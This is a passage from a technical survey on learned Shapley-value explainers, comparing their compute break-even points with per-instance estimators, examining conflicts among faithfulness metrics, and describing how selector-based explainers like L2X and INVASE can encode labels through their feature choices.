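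GradCAM, a gradient method that highlights the regions to which a network's late layers respond, took only 0.30 minutes per 1,000 images. Against GradCAM the break-even point is 146.49 / (0.00030 − 0.00004), or about 563,000 images. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Compared with | Imagenette, minutes per 1,000 | Break-even | CIFAR-10, minutes per 1,000 | Break-even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
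| KernelSHAP, hidden regions set to zero | 1,089.50 | 135 | 453.69 | 1,530 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 586.12 | 125 | 460.10 | 720 |
| DeepSHAP | 6.01 | 24,500 | 5.39 | 130,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 166,000 | 0.91 | 797,000 |
| GradCAM | 0.30 | 563,000 | 0.38 | 2.04 million |

The second row counts the surrogate's training time on both sides of the comparison. The CIFAR-10 figures are higher mainly because training took longer (693.57 minutes), on 50,000 images instead of 9,469.

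These numbers are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. KernelSHAP took 2.4 times as long on Imagenette as on CIFAR-10, although the network, image size and number of regions were the same. At the CIFAR-10 speed, the first break-even point would be 323 images instead of 135. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) repeated the timings on a newer graphics card. KernelSHAP with a surrogate took 8 seconds per Imagenette image instead of 35, which raises its break-even point from 125 images to about 560. GradCAM took 60 milliseconds instead of 18, perhaps because of a different implementation, and its break-even point fell to about 120,000 images.

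The methods also differ in accuracy. In the deletion test on Imagenette, which tracked how often the predicted class stayed the same, FastSHAP scored 0.51 (lower is better), GradCAM 0.52, KernelSHAP with a surrogate 0.61 and plain KernelSHAP 0.68. In the insertion test, where higher is better, KernelSHAP with a surrogate scored 0.82, FastSHAP 0.79, plain KernelSHAP 0.77 and GradCAM 0.74. A user who only wants to see the important regions gains little over GradCAM by training FastSHAP for 146 minutes. But GradCAM won't serve a user who needs Shapley values, because it doesn't estimate them.

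*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer to rank pixels for the best possible insertion and deletion scores, without using Shapley values. Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. The explainer had saved more computation than its training used after about 1,000, 14,000 or 19,000 images, depending on which of three per-image methods it replaced. Halving the number of masking steps cut training to about 2 hours and lowered all three break-even points.

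### Estimates at equal accuracy

Results from earlier sections give a rough break-even point at equal accuracy. Covert, Kim and Lee found that KernelSHAP with paired sampling needed about 40,000 evaluations to match their explainer for vision transformers. At 0.006 seconds per evaluation, that is 4 minutes per image. Training the explainer took 19 hours on two graphics cards. The break-even point is about 570 images, the number that two cards running KernelSHAP could explain in that time.

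The break-even point is similar when the explainer is trained on noisy labels. Covert, Kim and colleagues used 512 model evaluations to label each of 9,469 images, and 50 passes of training took as much computation as about 183 more evaluations per image, for a total of 6.6 million. The explainer was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 evaluations per image, so training it takes less computation than running KernelSHAP once there are more than about 330 images to explain.

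Accurate training labels raise the break-even point. If each label takes as much computation as explaining one new input with the sampler, the explainer can't save computation overall until it has explained more new inputs than there were labels. Yang and colleagues needed 5,000 reviews for good accuracy, so the break-even point would be above 5,000 new reviews, compared with running the same sampler on each one.

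All the image estimates compare the trained explainer with KernelSHAP. If a current estimator reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the evaluations, as some have on tabular data, the break-even point would rise from 330 images to 3,300.

### OperatorSHAP against a recent estimator

The study that comes closest to a fair comparison is *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026), which explains neural operators, networks that predict how a physical system behaves. For example, a neural operator might take the current temperature along a metal rod and predict the temperature a second later. An explanation divides the prediction at one point on the rod, the query point, among the cells of the input grid.

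Neural operators accept inputs on any grid, but a standard FastSHAP explainer has a fixed number of features. Stiller and colleagues therefore use a second neural operator as the explainer. It outputs a density over space, and adding up the density within a cell gives that cell's attribution. Training follows FastSHAP's procedure, except that each step also draws a query point, which the explainer receives as an extra input channel.

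For sufficiently smooth models, the Shapley values per unit of area approach a limit as the cells shrink. This limit, the Aumann–Shapley value, extends the Shapley value to infinitely many players and lets one explainer serve every grid.

Stiller and colleagues found the break-even point by plotting total model evaluations against the number of explanations, for grids of 256 cells. They gave each per-instance method enough evaluations to produce an error similar to the explainer's. The explainer's curve starts high and stays almost flat, because each new explanation needs only v(all) and v(none). The per-instance curves rise in a straight line from zero and cross the explainer's curve after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method.

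Those figures are far above the few hundred images estimated earlier, partly because training is long. If training runs for the maximum of 300 passes over 4,220 inputs, with 256 coalitions per input on each pass, it uses about 324 million model evaluations, roughly 50 times the total for the explainer trained on noisy image labels. A total of 324 million also implies that the per-instance methods needed between about 900 and 29,000 evaluations per explanation. Counting only model evaluations leaves out the explainer's own updates, but these add little because each comes with 256 evaluations of a network of similar size. It also leaves out the time RegressionMSR spends fitting trees, so measured in hours, the explainer would make up for its training after somewhat fewer explanations.

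At a small fixed budget, the most accurate method varies with the problem. The table shows each method's typical error relative to the length of the reference attributions, which came from RegressionMSR with 50,000 to 300,000 evaluations. KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR had 1,024 evaluations per explanation, or 2,048 on the 1,024-cell grid.

| Problem (cells) | RegressionMSR | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients | OperatorSHAP |
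| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves (256) | 0.805 | 0.317 | 0.094 | 0.195 |
| Heat in two dimensions (256) | 0.721 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.129 |
| Shallow water (256) | 0.575 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.311 |
| Shallow water (1,024) | 0.416 | 9.197 | 0.529 | 0.527 |
| Flow around a cylinder (64) | 0.181 | 0.130 | 0.415 | 0.315 |
| Flow around an aerofoil (64) | 0.255 | 0.212 | 1.004 | 0.657 |

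On the two flow problems, the samplers have 16 evaluations per cell and clearly beat the learned explainer. With the same budget per cell on a 64-cell version of the shallow-water problem, the explainer had the lowest error, at 0.093 compared with 0.258 for KernelSHAP and 0.416 for RegressionMSR. With 256 cells, the samplers have only four evaluations per cell, too few for RegressionMSR's trees to fit well. KernelSHAP breaks down at two per cell because its regression barely has a unique solution. Larger budgets help the samplers. On a reaction–diffusion problem with 256 cells, both matched the explainer's faithfulness at 8,192 evaluations but took about 3,600 times as long. On Burgers' equation and two-dimensional heat, RegressionMSR was still less faithful than the explainer at 32,768 evaluations.

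Integrated Gradients is the more serious competitor. It matched the explainer's faithfulness on Burgers' equation and two-dimensional heat with one or two gradient steps, because the models there are close to additive. Where it matched the explainer, it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation. If the explainer takes 10 milliseconds per run, it saves 5 to 9 milliseconds per explanation, and makes up for a three-hour training run after 1.2 to 2.2 million explanations.

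On the shallow-water and reaction–diffusion problems, Integrated Gradients never matched OperatorSHAP, no matter how many steps it used. It also fails when the value function can only be 0 or 1. Stiller and colleagues tested one that is 1 if the prediction is closer to its value for the full input than to its value for the baseline, and 0 otherwise. OperatorSHAP still worked with this function, but Integrated Gradients scores every cell zero because the function's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

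Stiller and colleagues concede that "few people outside the industry will need that many explanations" of an unchanged model. They expect the main users to be companies that monitor a model continuously or attach an explanation to every prediction.

### Cheaper training with LightningSHAP

Reducing the fixed cost brings the break-even point forward. LightningSHAP, the method of Napolitano and Cagliero, trains one network instead of a surrogate followed by an explainer. The network outputs one score per feature, and adding up the scores in a coalition and converting the sum to a probability gives a stand-in for the surrogate's prediction. The loss has four parts:

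- The prediction for a coalition should be close to the original model's output.
- The attributions in a coalition should add up to the change in that prediction, as in FastSHAP.
- Each attribution should be close to the effect of showing that feature alone.
- The prediction from all the features should equal the original model's output.

The third part doesn't point towards the Shapley values. In the loan game, showing income alone adds 4 points, but income's Shapley value is 6. FastSHAP's guarantee for a perfectly trained explainer therefore doesn't apply to LightningSHAP, and the evidence for LightningSHAP comes from experiments.

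LightningSHAP cut combined training and inference time by 25% to 60% relative to FastSHAP on medium and large tables, and by 30% to 55% on images. On the two smallest tables, with 491 and 877 training rows, it took about 50% longer to train than FastSHAP. It was closer to the reference Shapley values than FastSHAP on all ten tables. On Imagenette, LightningSHAP trained in 52 minutes, compared with 114 for FastSHAP, which lowers the break-even point against GradCAM from about 120,000 images to 55,000.

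Permutation sampling with about 12,000 evaluations per input was far more accurate than either, with errors 11 to 37 times smaller than LightningSHAP's. Seven of the ten tables have 12 features or fewer, so computing exact values for them takes at most 4,096 evaluations per input. On a table with four features, exact values take only 16 evaluations per input, while LightningSHAP trained for 652 seconds and still gave approximate values.

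### What moves the break-even point

An explainer describes only the version of the model it was trained on, so each time the model is retrained, a new explainer has to be trained and its training time made up again. If the model were retrained every day, then at FastSHAP's Imagenette times a user would have to explain 135 images a day for FastSHAP to take less total time than KernelSHAP, and 563,000 a day for it to take less than GradCAM. The explainer can also take much longer to train than the model. Stiller and colleagues trained their one-dimensional models in about 6 minutes and the explainers in 3 to 5 hours.

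Napolitano and Cagliero simulated retraining a network-intrusion detector every day for a week. LightningSHAP took up to 70% less total time than FastSHAP. This saving matters if the system must explain every connection, since hundreds of thousands can arrive in a day. For an analyst who reads a few dozen alerts, permutation sampling would be the better choice, because its errors in the same test were 11 to 14 times smaller.

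Changing the value function also requires training a new explainer, whereas a sampler only needs a different setting. Stiller and colleagues trained separate explainers for two baselines in a model of water seeping through porous ground, and the reference values for the two baselines had a correlation of −0.24.

Explaining more output classes adds little computation for KernelSHAP or FastSHAP. One run of a classifier returns the scores for all classes, so KernelSHAP can reuse the same coalitions for each class, and FastSHAP's explainer outputs a map for every class at once. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass per class. For all ten Imagenette classes, GradCAM would take up to ten times as long, and the break-even point would fall from 563,000 images to about 50,000. Samplers can also reuse evaluations for a neural operator, since each run predicts the whole output field. Someone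 who wants explanations at many points of one simulation would therefore need more of them before OperatorSHAP broke even.

Suppose the model sits behind an interface that charges a tenth of a cent per call. Labelling 9,469 images with 512 calls each takes 4.8 million calls and costs about $4,800. KernelSHAP with 20,000 calls would cost $20 per image, so the labels pay for themselves after about 240 images. This break-even point is the same at any price per call. Training a surrogate takes far fewer calls, only one per training image, and an explainer and a sampler can then both run on the surrogate without further calls. High prices are therefore a reason to train a surrogate, whether or not one also trains an explainer.

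Training an explainer takes more computation up front when the model being explained is large. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that FastSHAP took three days to converge for a text classifier on one A100 graphics card, which had to hold two language models in memory.

Sometimes the wait for each explanation matters more than the total computing time. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining models of time series, needs 17.9 seconds to compute its exact attributions for one heartbeat in an electrocardiogram, and its learned explainer is about 1,000 times faster. The exact version is too slow for a bedside monitor that explains every beat, regardless of the break-even point. But a strict time limit rules out only samplers, since GradCAM also runs in milliseconds.

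Per-instance computation is nearly always better for a few dozen inputs, such as disputed loan decisions, but the choice is less clear for a few hundred. In the compute-matched test by Covert, Kim and colleagues, an explainer trained on noisy labels for 250 images was more accurate on those images than KernelSHAP.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares learned explainers with per-input methods at equal accuracy while counting all the computation and using current estimators for both. Jethani and colleagues compared methods of unequal accuracy. Covert, Kim and colleagues matched the total computation but compared only against KernelSHAP. Stiller and colleagues matched the error and included RegressionMSR, but not OddSHAP or ShapleyOG, and their models predict physical fields.

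To settle this, researchers could take one large image or language model, fix the value function, and give per-instance computation and a learned explainer the same total computing time for 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 inputs. The per-instance method would use the best current estimator, and the learned explainer would train on labels from that same estimator. The total should include the time spent on the surrogate, fitting trees, and searching for good training settings, which Stiller and colleagues mention but leave out of their totals. Computing the reference values would add the most time. At a million evaluations per image and 0.006 seconds per evaluation, 100 images would take one graphics card about a week.

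## Does closeness to the Shapley value make an explanation faithful?

Comparing explainers at equal accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured, because the measures in use can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Even exact Shapley values can score poorly on a test that measures something other than a feature's average contribution.

### Distance from reference values

Researchers who have reference values φ for an input can compare the estimates φ̂ with them in several ways:

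- Squared error, Σ(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)², depends mostly on the largest errors.
- Absolute error, Σ|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ|, counts ten errors of 1 point the same as one error of 10 points.
- Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Recall@k is the share of the true top k features that the estimate also puts in its top k.
- R² is 1 − Σ(φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ)² / Σ(φᵢ − φ̄)², where φ̄ is the mean reference value. An estimate that gives every feature the mean scores 0.

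The exact values in the loan game are (6, 4, 0). Three estimates of them compare as follows:

| Estimate | Squared error | Absolute error | Rank correlation | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5, 5.5, 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 8, 6, 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 12, 8, 0 | 52 | 10 | 1 | −1.79 |

The estimate with the smallest error ranks the wrong feature first, while the one with the largest error ranks every feature correctly. A lender needs the correct ranking if it must name the main reason for a decision, and a small error if it reports points.

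All of these measures take the value function as given, so they can't show whether it suits the purpose of the explanation.

### Hiding features one at a time or in groups

Tests based on the model's behaviour don't need reference values. The simplest test hides one feature at a time and correlates the resulting drops in output with the explanation's scores, as Wang and colleagues did for SHEAR. In the loan game, the drops are 8, 6 and 0. The exact Shapley values have a correlation of 0.996 with these drops, and the estimate (8, 6, 0) has a correlation of 1.

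That gap is tiny, but it can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose another lender's network adds 8 points for a good salary, which either a payslip or a tax return can prove, and 2 points for a long tenancy. The Shapley values are 4 for the payslip, 4 for the tax return and 2 for the tenancy. Hiding only the payslip doesn't change the score, because the tax return still proves the salary, and hiding only the tax return doesn't change it either. Hiding each input alone gives drops of 0, 0 and 2, and their correlation with the exact Shapley values is −1.

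Hiding several features together reveals such duplicates. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) proposed a property called sensitivity-n, which requires that removing any n features change the output by exactly the sum of their scores. None of the methods the paper compared had this property for every n. No attribution could have it for every n in the first loan game, because the scores would have to be (8, 6, 0) for n = 1 and (6, 4, 2) for n = 2, and add up to 10 for n = 3. In practice, researchers draw random groups of n features and report the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output.

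Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error. If D is a randomly drawn group of features to hide, it is

average of [ φ(D) − (v(all) − v(all without D)) ]²

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proved that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on how one draws D. If D is always a single feature, the drops (8, 6, 0) are optimal, with an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values (6, 4, 0) have an infidelity of 8/3. If D follows the Shapley kernel and the explanation must satisfy efficiency, the Shapley values are optimal. So closeness to the Shapley value is one kind of faithfulness, which weights groups of features by the Shapley kernel.

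Correlations over groups can also look better than they are. Covert and colleagues tested their explainer for vision transformers with a measure that mixes groups of all sizes:

| Method | ImageNette, true class | ImageNette, other classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Shapley | 0.711 | 0.672 |
| RISE | 0.704 | −0.681 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.703 | −0.683 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 0.294 |

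SmoothGrad nearly matches ViT Shapley for the true class, even though it failed to beat a random order in the insertion and deletion tests. This is probably because the groups differ in size. If all scores are positive, a larger group has a larger sum, and hiding more patches also lowers the probability of the true class further. A map that gave every patch the same score would benefit in the same way. For the other classes, hiding patches tends to raise the probability, which would explain why the sign flips. Sensitivity-n avoids this problem by comparing only groups of the same size.

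### Insertion and deletion can favour different orders

Insertion and deletion tests use only the ranking. If Top(k) contains the k features with the highest scores, the two results are

insertion = average of v(Top(k)) over k = 0, …, d
deletion = average of v(all without Top(k)) over k = 0, …, d

For the lender that accepts two proofs of salary, no order gives both the highest insertion score and the lowest deletion score:

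| Order | Outputs during insertion | Average | Outputs during deletion | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payslip, tax return, tenancy | 0, 8, 8, 10 | 6.5 | 10, 10, 2, 0 | 5.5 |
| Payslip, tenancy, tax return | 0, 8, 10, 10 | 7 | 10, 10, 8, 0 | 7 |

An explanation scores best on insertion if it ranks one proof of salary first and new information next. For deletion, both proofs should come first, because the model's score barely falls while either remains. The exact Shapley values rank both proofs ahead of the tenancy, so they get the best deletion score but not the best insertion score.

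Such conflicts are common in practice. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark, EvalAttAI, in which methods that did well on one of the two tests did poorly on the other.

### Why FastSHAP wins one test and loses the other

The same split appears in the image results of Jethani and colleagues, who call the tests inclusion and exclusion and measure accuracy as the share of images that keep their predicted class. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with a surrogate estimate the same Shapley values, so one might expect the method with the closer estimates to score better on both tests.

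| Method | Imagenette, exclusion (lower is better) | Imagenette, inclusion (higher is better) | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastSHAP | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP with a surrogate | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP, hidden regions set to zero | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

FastSHAP is clearly ahead on exclusion and behind on inclusion for both datasets. The pattern is the same when the tests use the log-odds of the predicted class instead of accuracy, so it isn't caused by accuracy jumping when the top class changes.

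Sampling noise explains part of it. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with its default of 2,440 coalitions, a small fraction of what it needs to converge on a vision transformer, and they describe the resulting maps as noisy. Noise alone should worsen both scores, but KernelSHAP with a surrogate has the best inclusion score on both datasets.

A more complete explanation is that neighbouring image regions partly duplicate each other, like the payslip and the tax return. A noisy ranking scatters its top regions across the picture. Showing those regions reveals many parts of the object, which improves the inclusion result. Removing them worsens the exclusion result, because their neighbours still show much the same thing. Yeh and colleagues similarly point out that removing random pixels loses little information while the surrounding pixels remain. A learned explainer tends to produce smooth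 maps, whose top regions form a solid block. Removing the block hides the object, but the first few regions shown in an inclusion test are next to each other and contain much of the same information.

GradCAM fits this account. It produces smooth maps without estimating Shapley values, and on Imagenette it nearly matched FastSHAP on exclusion but trailed it on inclusion. Highlighting scattered regions isn't enough for a good inclusion score, though, since Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also highlight scattered regions and did poorly on both tests.

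The evaluator, a separate network that scores partly hidden images, adds some uncertainty. Jethani and colleagues trained it on coalitions drawn uniformly from all possible ones. With 196 regions, more than 99% of such coalitions show between 77 and 119 regions. Both tests run from no visible regions to all 196, so almost four fifths of each curve lies outside the range that was common in training. The gaps in the training images were also scattered randomly, which makes them more like the gaps a noisy ranking produces than the solid blocks a smooth one produces. Nobody has measured how much these differences affect the scores.

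Jethani and colleagues conclude that FastSHAP is the most versatile method because only it does well on both tests. That fairly describes the table, but the exclusion result is weak evidence that FastSHAP's scores are closer to the Shapley values. A more direct check would be to run KernelSHAP to convergence on a few dozen of these images, blur a copy of its maps, and test the original and blurred maps in the same way. On vision transformers, converged values beat the learned explainer at deletion, which suggests that FastSHAP's lead on exclusion might disappear too.

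### The way of hiding features affects the target and the test

The two KernelSHAP rows in the table use the same estimator with different value functions. The version with a surrogate scores better in all four columns, but the evaluator also learned from masked images, much as the surrogate did. We therefore can't tell whether the better scores reflect a better explanation or a closer match between the explanation and the test.

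The hiring example from Merrick and Taly makes the problem easy to see. For the model that recommends every man, hiding one feature of the strong male applicant has these effects:

| How the test hides a feature | Drop when "male" is hidden | Drop when "lifting" is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline | 1.0 | 0 |
| Random replacement | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional expectation | 0 | 0 |

With the conditional expectation, neither feature seems to matter, because every good lifter in the data is a man and most people in the data are men. The exact conditional Shapley values are equal, at 0.05 for each feature, but a fixed-baseline test separates the two features completely. The values would therefore fail that test even though they were computed correctly.

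Even for a linear model, the best explanation can depend on how features are hidden. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a deletion test sets features to zero, the best methods, including Integrated Gradients, multiply each weight by the feature's value. If the test adds uniform noise instead, the best methods rank features by their weights alone. Suppose one feature has value 10 and weight 1, and another has value 1 and weight 3. Setting each to zero changes the output by 10 and 3 respectively. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, which reverses the order.

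Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 image classifier. The deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the hidden pixels, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, and the best-scoring methods were those that brought the image back to something familiar in the fewest steps. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from fairly normal images.

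Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested both removed information and kept images realistic. With most of them, the classifier made confident predictions even for images that contained only the replacement. They improved the trade-off by generating, for each model, a replacement that activates none of the features in its second-to-last layer.

*AttributionLab* (2023) found, in a synthetic setting where the important features were known in advance, that the insertion and deletion measures agreed only partly with the known answer when the model responded to hidden pixels as unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the classifier on masked images, as Covert and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the test results then apply to the fine-tuned copy, not the original classifier.

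High scores can also come from optimising for the test directly. Schinagl and colleagues trained their explainer this way, so its good scores show that training worked, but the faithfulness of its maps needs other evidence. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion curve and then examined the network's hidden layers. A high insertion score shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce a confident output, but not that the network reached that output in the same way as for the full image. Even black inputs without any content could produce high confidence.

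### Retraining after removal

Retraining is another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top share of pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
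3. Train a new model on the altered images, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.
4. Measure how far its test accuracy falls, and repeat for other shares and methods.

The new model was trained on images with pixels removed, so a fall in accuracy means the removed pixels held information that the remaining pixels don't. The test takes a lot of computation because each method needs new models for each fraction of pixels removed.

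However, ROAR measures what information the data contains rather than what the original model uses. Suppose the lender's network relied only on the payslip. An explanation that ranked the payslip first would be right, but a network retrained without the payslip would learn to use the tax return and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues note that when features are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

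The pattern of gaps can also help the retrained model. When Covert and colleagues retrained their ImageNette classifier on the masked images, several other methods outperformed their explainer, probably because the outline of the removed patches revealed the object. When they retrained the classifier without information about each patch's position, accuracy again fell fastest with their explainer when few patches were removed.

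Smooth maps also have an advantage in ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR result to the level of GradCAM. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps with operations that used neither the model nor the data, and so could not add information about the model. The ROAR scores often improved anyway. Blurrier maps tended to score better on three image datasets, and also in ROAD, a variant of the test. A learned explainer that smooths its output could therefore score better without being more faithful.

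### An audit with people

None of the tests so far involved people. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked whether explanations that score well are also more useful to their readers. They compared eight value functions, including two fixed baselines (zeros and means), random replacement, and the conditional expectation. For each one, they trained the same kind of explainer with a FastSHAP-style loss, so that every explanation took a single forward pass. Otherwise, the different algorithms and running times that normally come with different value functions would have confused the comparison.

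The explained models were logistic regressions and tree ensembles for five risk datasets, one from a real fraud-detection system. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. Each screen showed the model's score, a chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short reasons derived from them. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The same people saw explanations based on different value functions in random order, without knowing which was used, and some cases had no explanation.

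No value function reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but several raised confidence. The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Value function | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
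| Baseline of zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Random replacement | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Random replacement, each feature separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from counterfactual cases | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

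The value function that scored best on deletion and the one that scored best on insertion were the two that participants found most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence either. Participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on few features, although researchers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, because participants became more confident in their decisions without making better ones.

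The study didn't fully control for computation, because its explainers differed in accuracy. Compared with long KernelSHAP runs, the explainer for the baseline of zeros found the correct top feature in 90% of cases, against 63% for the conditional expectation and 53% for counterfactual cases. The last two value functions also raised people's confidence the most, so people may have gained confidence from charts that often put the wrong feature first. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences to the value functions, but for these two they can't rule out approximation error.

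The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For random replacement of each feature separately, the data are consistent with an odds ratio from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible. And the audit provides little evidence about whether insertion and deletion measure faithfulness, because an explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help anyone who already sees the model's score.

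### Matching the measure to the claim

Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several measures along with their disagreements, because a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another. That still leaves an auditor with conflicting results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that most of these conflicts aren't measurement errors. A list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and each measure tests one such reading. The choice therefore has to come from what the explanation is for:

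| Claim | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scores are the Shapley values of this v | Squared or absolute error, R² | Takes v as given |
| These are the k features with the largest Shapley values | Recall@k, rank correlation | Ignores the size of the scores |
| Hiding this feature alone would change the output by this much | Single-feature removal | Misses duplicates |
| The scores predict the effect of hiding groups | Infidelity, sensitivity-n | Depends on which groups one draws |
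| The prediction depends on the top features | Deletion | Depends on how one hides features |
| The top features are enough for the prediction | Insertion | Relies on mostly empty inputs |
| The features hold information that others lack | ROAR | Describes new models, favours blurry maps |
| The explanation helps people decide | Trial with a no-explanation group | Needs many participants |

A learned Shapley explainer should be evaluated first by its error against converged reference values, because this is the only measure here of how well the explainer does what it was trained to do. Behavioural tests are more useful for choosing between Shapley values and another kind of explanation.

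Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed grouping related features into factors, computing Shapley values against the profile of an approved applicant, and listing the factors with the largest values. Grouping removes some of the conflicts between measures. Combining the payslip and the tax return into one factor, proof of salary, gives it a Shapley value of 8 and the tenancy a value of 2. Hiding each factor alone gives the same numbers, and the same order of factors is best for both insertion and deletion.

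The law also limits the choice of value function. For credit scoring systems, official guidance requires the reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored. Conditional Shapley values can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model never uses, so a notice based on them could break this rule even if the explainer reproduced them exactly. The mathematics of the Shapley value also doesn't determine whether the largest average contributions are the "principal reasons" the law requires.

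## Can a learned explainer give away the answer instead of explaining it?

An American lender that rejects an applicant sends a short list of reasons, not a score for every feature. Some learned explainers produce such a list directly by selecting a few features of each input. The best known are L2X and INVASE, both from 2018, which train two networks together:

- A selector receives the complete input and chooses which features to show.
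- A predictor receives only the chosen features, with the rest masked, and predicts the label.

INVASE trains the pair to maximise the average of

log(probability the predictor gives to the correct label) − λ · (number of features shown)

so the length of the list can vary from one input to the next. L2X has no penalty and shows a fixed number of features, k. After training, the selector explains a new input in one forward pass.

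A predictor given only three features also receives information about which three the selector chose, so its accuracy may not mean that the features themselves contain what matters.

### Signalling the class through the choice of feature

Suppose the lender trains such a pair on past decisions. The two networks could settle on this arrangement:

1. The selector processes the complete application and works out the decision.
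2. It shows only the postcode if the decision is approval, and only the income if it is rejection.
3. The predictor learns that a visible postcode means approval and a visible income means rejection, whatever their values.

Together, the explainer and predictor are as accurate as a network that sees all the features, but they are penalized for selecting only one. Every approved applicant is told that the postcode was decisive, although it has no effect on the score. In this failure, called encoding, the explainer's choice of features reveals the class.

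In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that the penalised objective favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the optimal solution shows at most one feature per input. This is because D features allow D + 1 masks that show at most one feature, which is enough to give each class its own mask. An image of 784 pixels has 785 such masks for ten digits. It also has 307,721 masks that show at most two pixels, which the selector can use when labels are uncertain to signal how confident the prediction should be.

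The same thing happened when Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to select one pixel from each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its predictor, which received only that pixel, reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel.

### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

A selection can also mislead even when every feature in it is relevant. An example from the same paper involves patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin shows whether the heart is injured. If it is, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will survive. If not, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can show the predictor the heart scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The choice of image then reveals the blood test result, so showing the test as well would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. Jethani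 and colleagues proved that the optimal solution leaves out features whose only role is to decide which others matter.

One test of this used three synthetic datasets with eleven features each. The sign of the eleventh feature decides which of the others determine the label, so the eleventh matters for every input. INVASE selected it for only 38% to 47% of inputs, and L2X for 24% to 62%.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, explain why the rate is often close to half. These methods typically set hidden features to zero, and real measurements are almost never exactly zero. The selector can show the eleventh feature when it is negative and hide it when it is positive, and the predictor can treat an exact zero as "positive". In their own runs, INVASE found the feature about 51% of the time, and this omission explained nearly all of its misses. When they added the feature back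 wherever it was missing, the share of relevant features found rose from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

### Training the predictor on random selections

Jethani and colleagues propose a test, EVAL-X, that replaces the predictor with a separate evaluator. During the evaluator's training, each feature is visible with probability 1/2, regardless of the input. The pattern of visible features then carries no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from their values. If the explainer's own predictor can predict accurately from a selection of features but the evaluator can't, the selection probably encodes the answer. FastSHAP's surrogate learns in much the same way as the evaluator, but from the model's outputs instead of the labels.

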